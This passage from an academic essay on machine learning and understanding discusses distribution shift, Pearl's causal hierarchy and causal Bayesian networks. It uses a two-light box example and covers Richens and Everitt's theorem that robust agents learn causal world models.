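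This reply is strong because it uses only samples and error rates, but the result depends on which distributions are in the set. If the ground matches the animal in 92 to 98 percent of photographs, the ground classifier has a worst-case risk of 8 percent and still beats the animal classifier. If the range is 80 to 98 percent, its worst-case risk is 20 percent and it loses. We cannot tell from the original photographs which range is right. Invariant prediction also fails if the ground matches the animal in 95 percent of photographs in both countries, because nothing in the data then leads the learner to discard the ground.

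An assessor could choose the set by trying out changes until a favoured learner did best. That would assume the distinction the theory was supposed to supply. But an assessor who decides beforehand that the domain includes animals on any kind of ground has only described the task, as in Freeborn's test.

The assessor does bring in some knowledge, though. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", but it is a fact that a cow on sand is still a cow. The frequencies in the original dataset don't contain that fact, since the ground is the better predictor of species there.

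### Seeing and doing

Knowing that a cow on sand is still a cow means knowing what would happen if somebody moved it. Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that no amount of passive observation can supply such knowledge. He divides questions into three levels. Questions about association concern *P*(*y* | *x*), as when someone reads a barometer, and questions about intervention concern *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), as when someone pushes its needle. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what actually happened. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. For example, a shop cannot learn from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers may react differently than they did when the price rose for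 other reasons.

Two variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose a sealed box has a red light and a green light. In one model, the red light comes on at random half the time, and a circuit makes the green light match it 90 percent of the time. In the other model, the two lights swap roles.

| | Red controls green | Green controls red |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 45% | 45% |
| Both off | 45% | 45% |
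| Only red on | 5% | 5% |
| Only green on | 5% | 5% |
| Green on when someone forces red on | 90% | 50% |

Someone could watch the box for years without learning which model was right. The Bayes factor between the two models would stay at 1, and a classifier that predicted the green light from the red one would have a risk of 10 percent under either model. Experiments would settle the question quickly. If someone forced the red light on ten times and the green light came on nine times, the Bayes factor would be about 40 in favour of the first model.

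Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this situation is normal. They describe the target by a structural causal model, which consists of background variables with a probability distribution and a function for each remaining variable that sets its value from its causes and the background. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the formal version of their causal hierarchy theorem. For a given model, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. By this theorem, the models for which this happens have measure zero, which means roughly that a model picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them. For the step from observation to intervention, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal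 Inference* that the collapse never happens, so the observed distribution never determines the effects of all interventions.

These results concern what follows from the data alone. With causal assumptions, observations can sometimes be enough. If *Z* is the only thing that affects both *X* and *Y*, and *Y* does not affect *X*, then

*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*), summed over the values of *z*.

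We can estimate every term on the right from observational data. But Pearl points out that we cannot use the data to test the assumptions in this example, so the answer is only as reliable as the outside knowledge that supports them.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that when a model trained only on observational data appears to reason about causes, it must be using regularities in that data without genuine causal understanding. The theorem does not establish this for language models, because their training text includes reports of experiments. A report that a drug lowered blood pressure in a randomized trial gives information about an intervention, even to a reader who has never given anyone a drug.

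### Probability with arrows

Bayesians can represent the difference between the two boxes by using hypotheses with more structure. The observed distribution over the lights can be factored in two ways:

*P*(red, green) = *P*(red) × *P*(green | red) = *P*(green) × *P*(red | green).

A causal Bayesian network adds arrows from causes to effects and a rule for interventions. When someone sets a variable, the rule deletes that variable's factor and keeps the others. If the arrow runs from red to green, forcing the red light on deletes *P*(red) and leaves *P*(green | red), which is 90 percent. If the arrow runs from green to red, it deletes *P*(red | green) and leaves *P*(green), which is 50 percent.

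The numbers are ordinary probabilities, and a Bayesian can assign priors to the two diagrams and update them after experiments. But the arrows and the deletion rule do not follow from the laws of probability. Bayesian probability can therefore express a causal difference once someone has stated hypotheses about causes, but it cannot derive that difference from a distribution over observations.

How much this counts against the two frameworks depends on what understanding requires. Freeborn's basic account does not require causal understanding, the ability to predict how the property would respond if someone changed its causes. The account does involve some interventions, such as pasting a cow onto a picture of a beach, but these leave the property unchanged. A learner that predicts the green light from the red one, without knowing what forcing the red light on would do, could still have structural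 understanding of the box, so its ignorance is a serious failure only on a more demanding account.

### What robustness requires

Pearl also claimed that no system can cope with changed conditions unless it has a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of this claim. They consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on its environment. Its regret is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best possible decision. If the agent has no regret under a large enough set of changes to the environment, an observer can use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causal network over all the variables that influence the payoff. If the regret is small, the observer gets an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links. Conversely, they prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions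 under such changes.

The proof relies on finding the point at which a change in the environment alters the best decision. In the example of the lights, suppose an agent bets on whether the green light is on, without seeing either light, and wins one point if it is right. Someone tells the agent that they will force the red light on with probability *q*, and otherwise force the green light off. If red controls green, the green light is on with probability 0.9*q*, so the best bet switches from "off" to "on" at *q* = 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If green controls red, the probability is 0.5*q*, so "on" is never the better bet. An observer who varies *q* and records the agent's bets can therefore distinguish the models and recover the 90 percent by dividing 0.5 by the switching point. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.02 points, it may switch anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.57, and the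 observer can only place the probability between 88 and 92 percent.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a value or adding a constant. The agent is told which change has occurred, which makes its task easier, so an agent that wasn't told would need at least as much knowledge. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, which allows classification and betting but excludes driving. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that claims the result for tasks where the decision does affect the environment. The theorem also has rare exceptions. For example, if a variable changes only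 how widely the payoffs vary and not their average, the agent's decisions may reveal nothing about it.

The theorem strengthens the statistical reply, because an assessor can specify local interventions without knowing which variables cause which. Low risk over a suitable set of distributions can therefore require causal knowledge that the assessor does not have. The assessor must still know what the variables are and how to change one at a time, so the test includes information about interventions, as the causal hierarchy theorem requires. The agent's training data and built-in assumptions must also determine the causal structure, or no training method can make the agent this robust.

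Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having learned a causal model. They prove only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as such a model. Suppose an agent looked up its bets in a table that listed the best bet for every value of *q* to three decimal places. An observer could recover the 90 percent almost exactly from the table, but the agent would not be deriving its bets from a model of the box.
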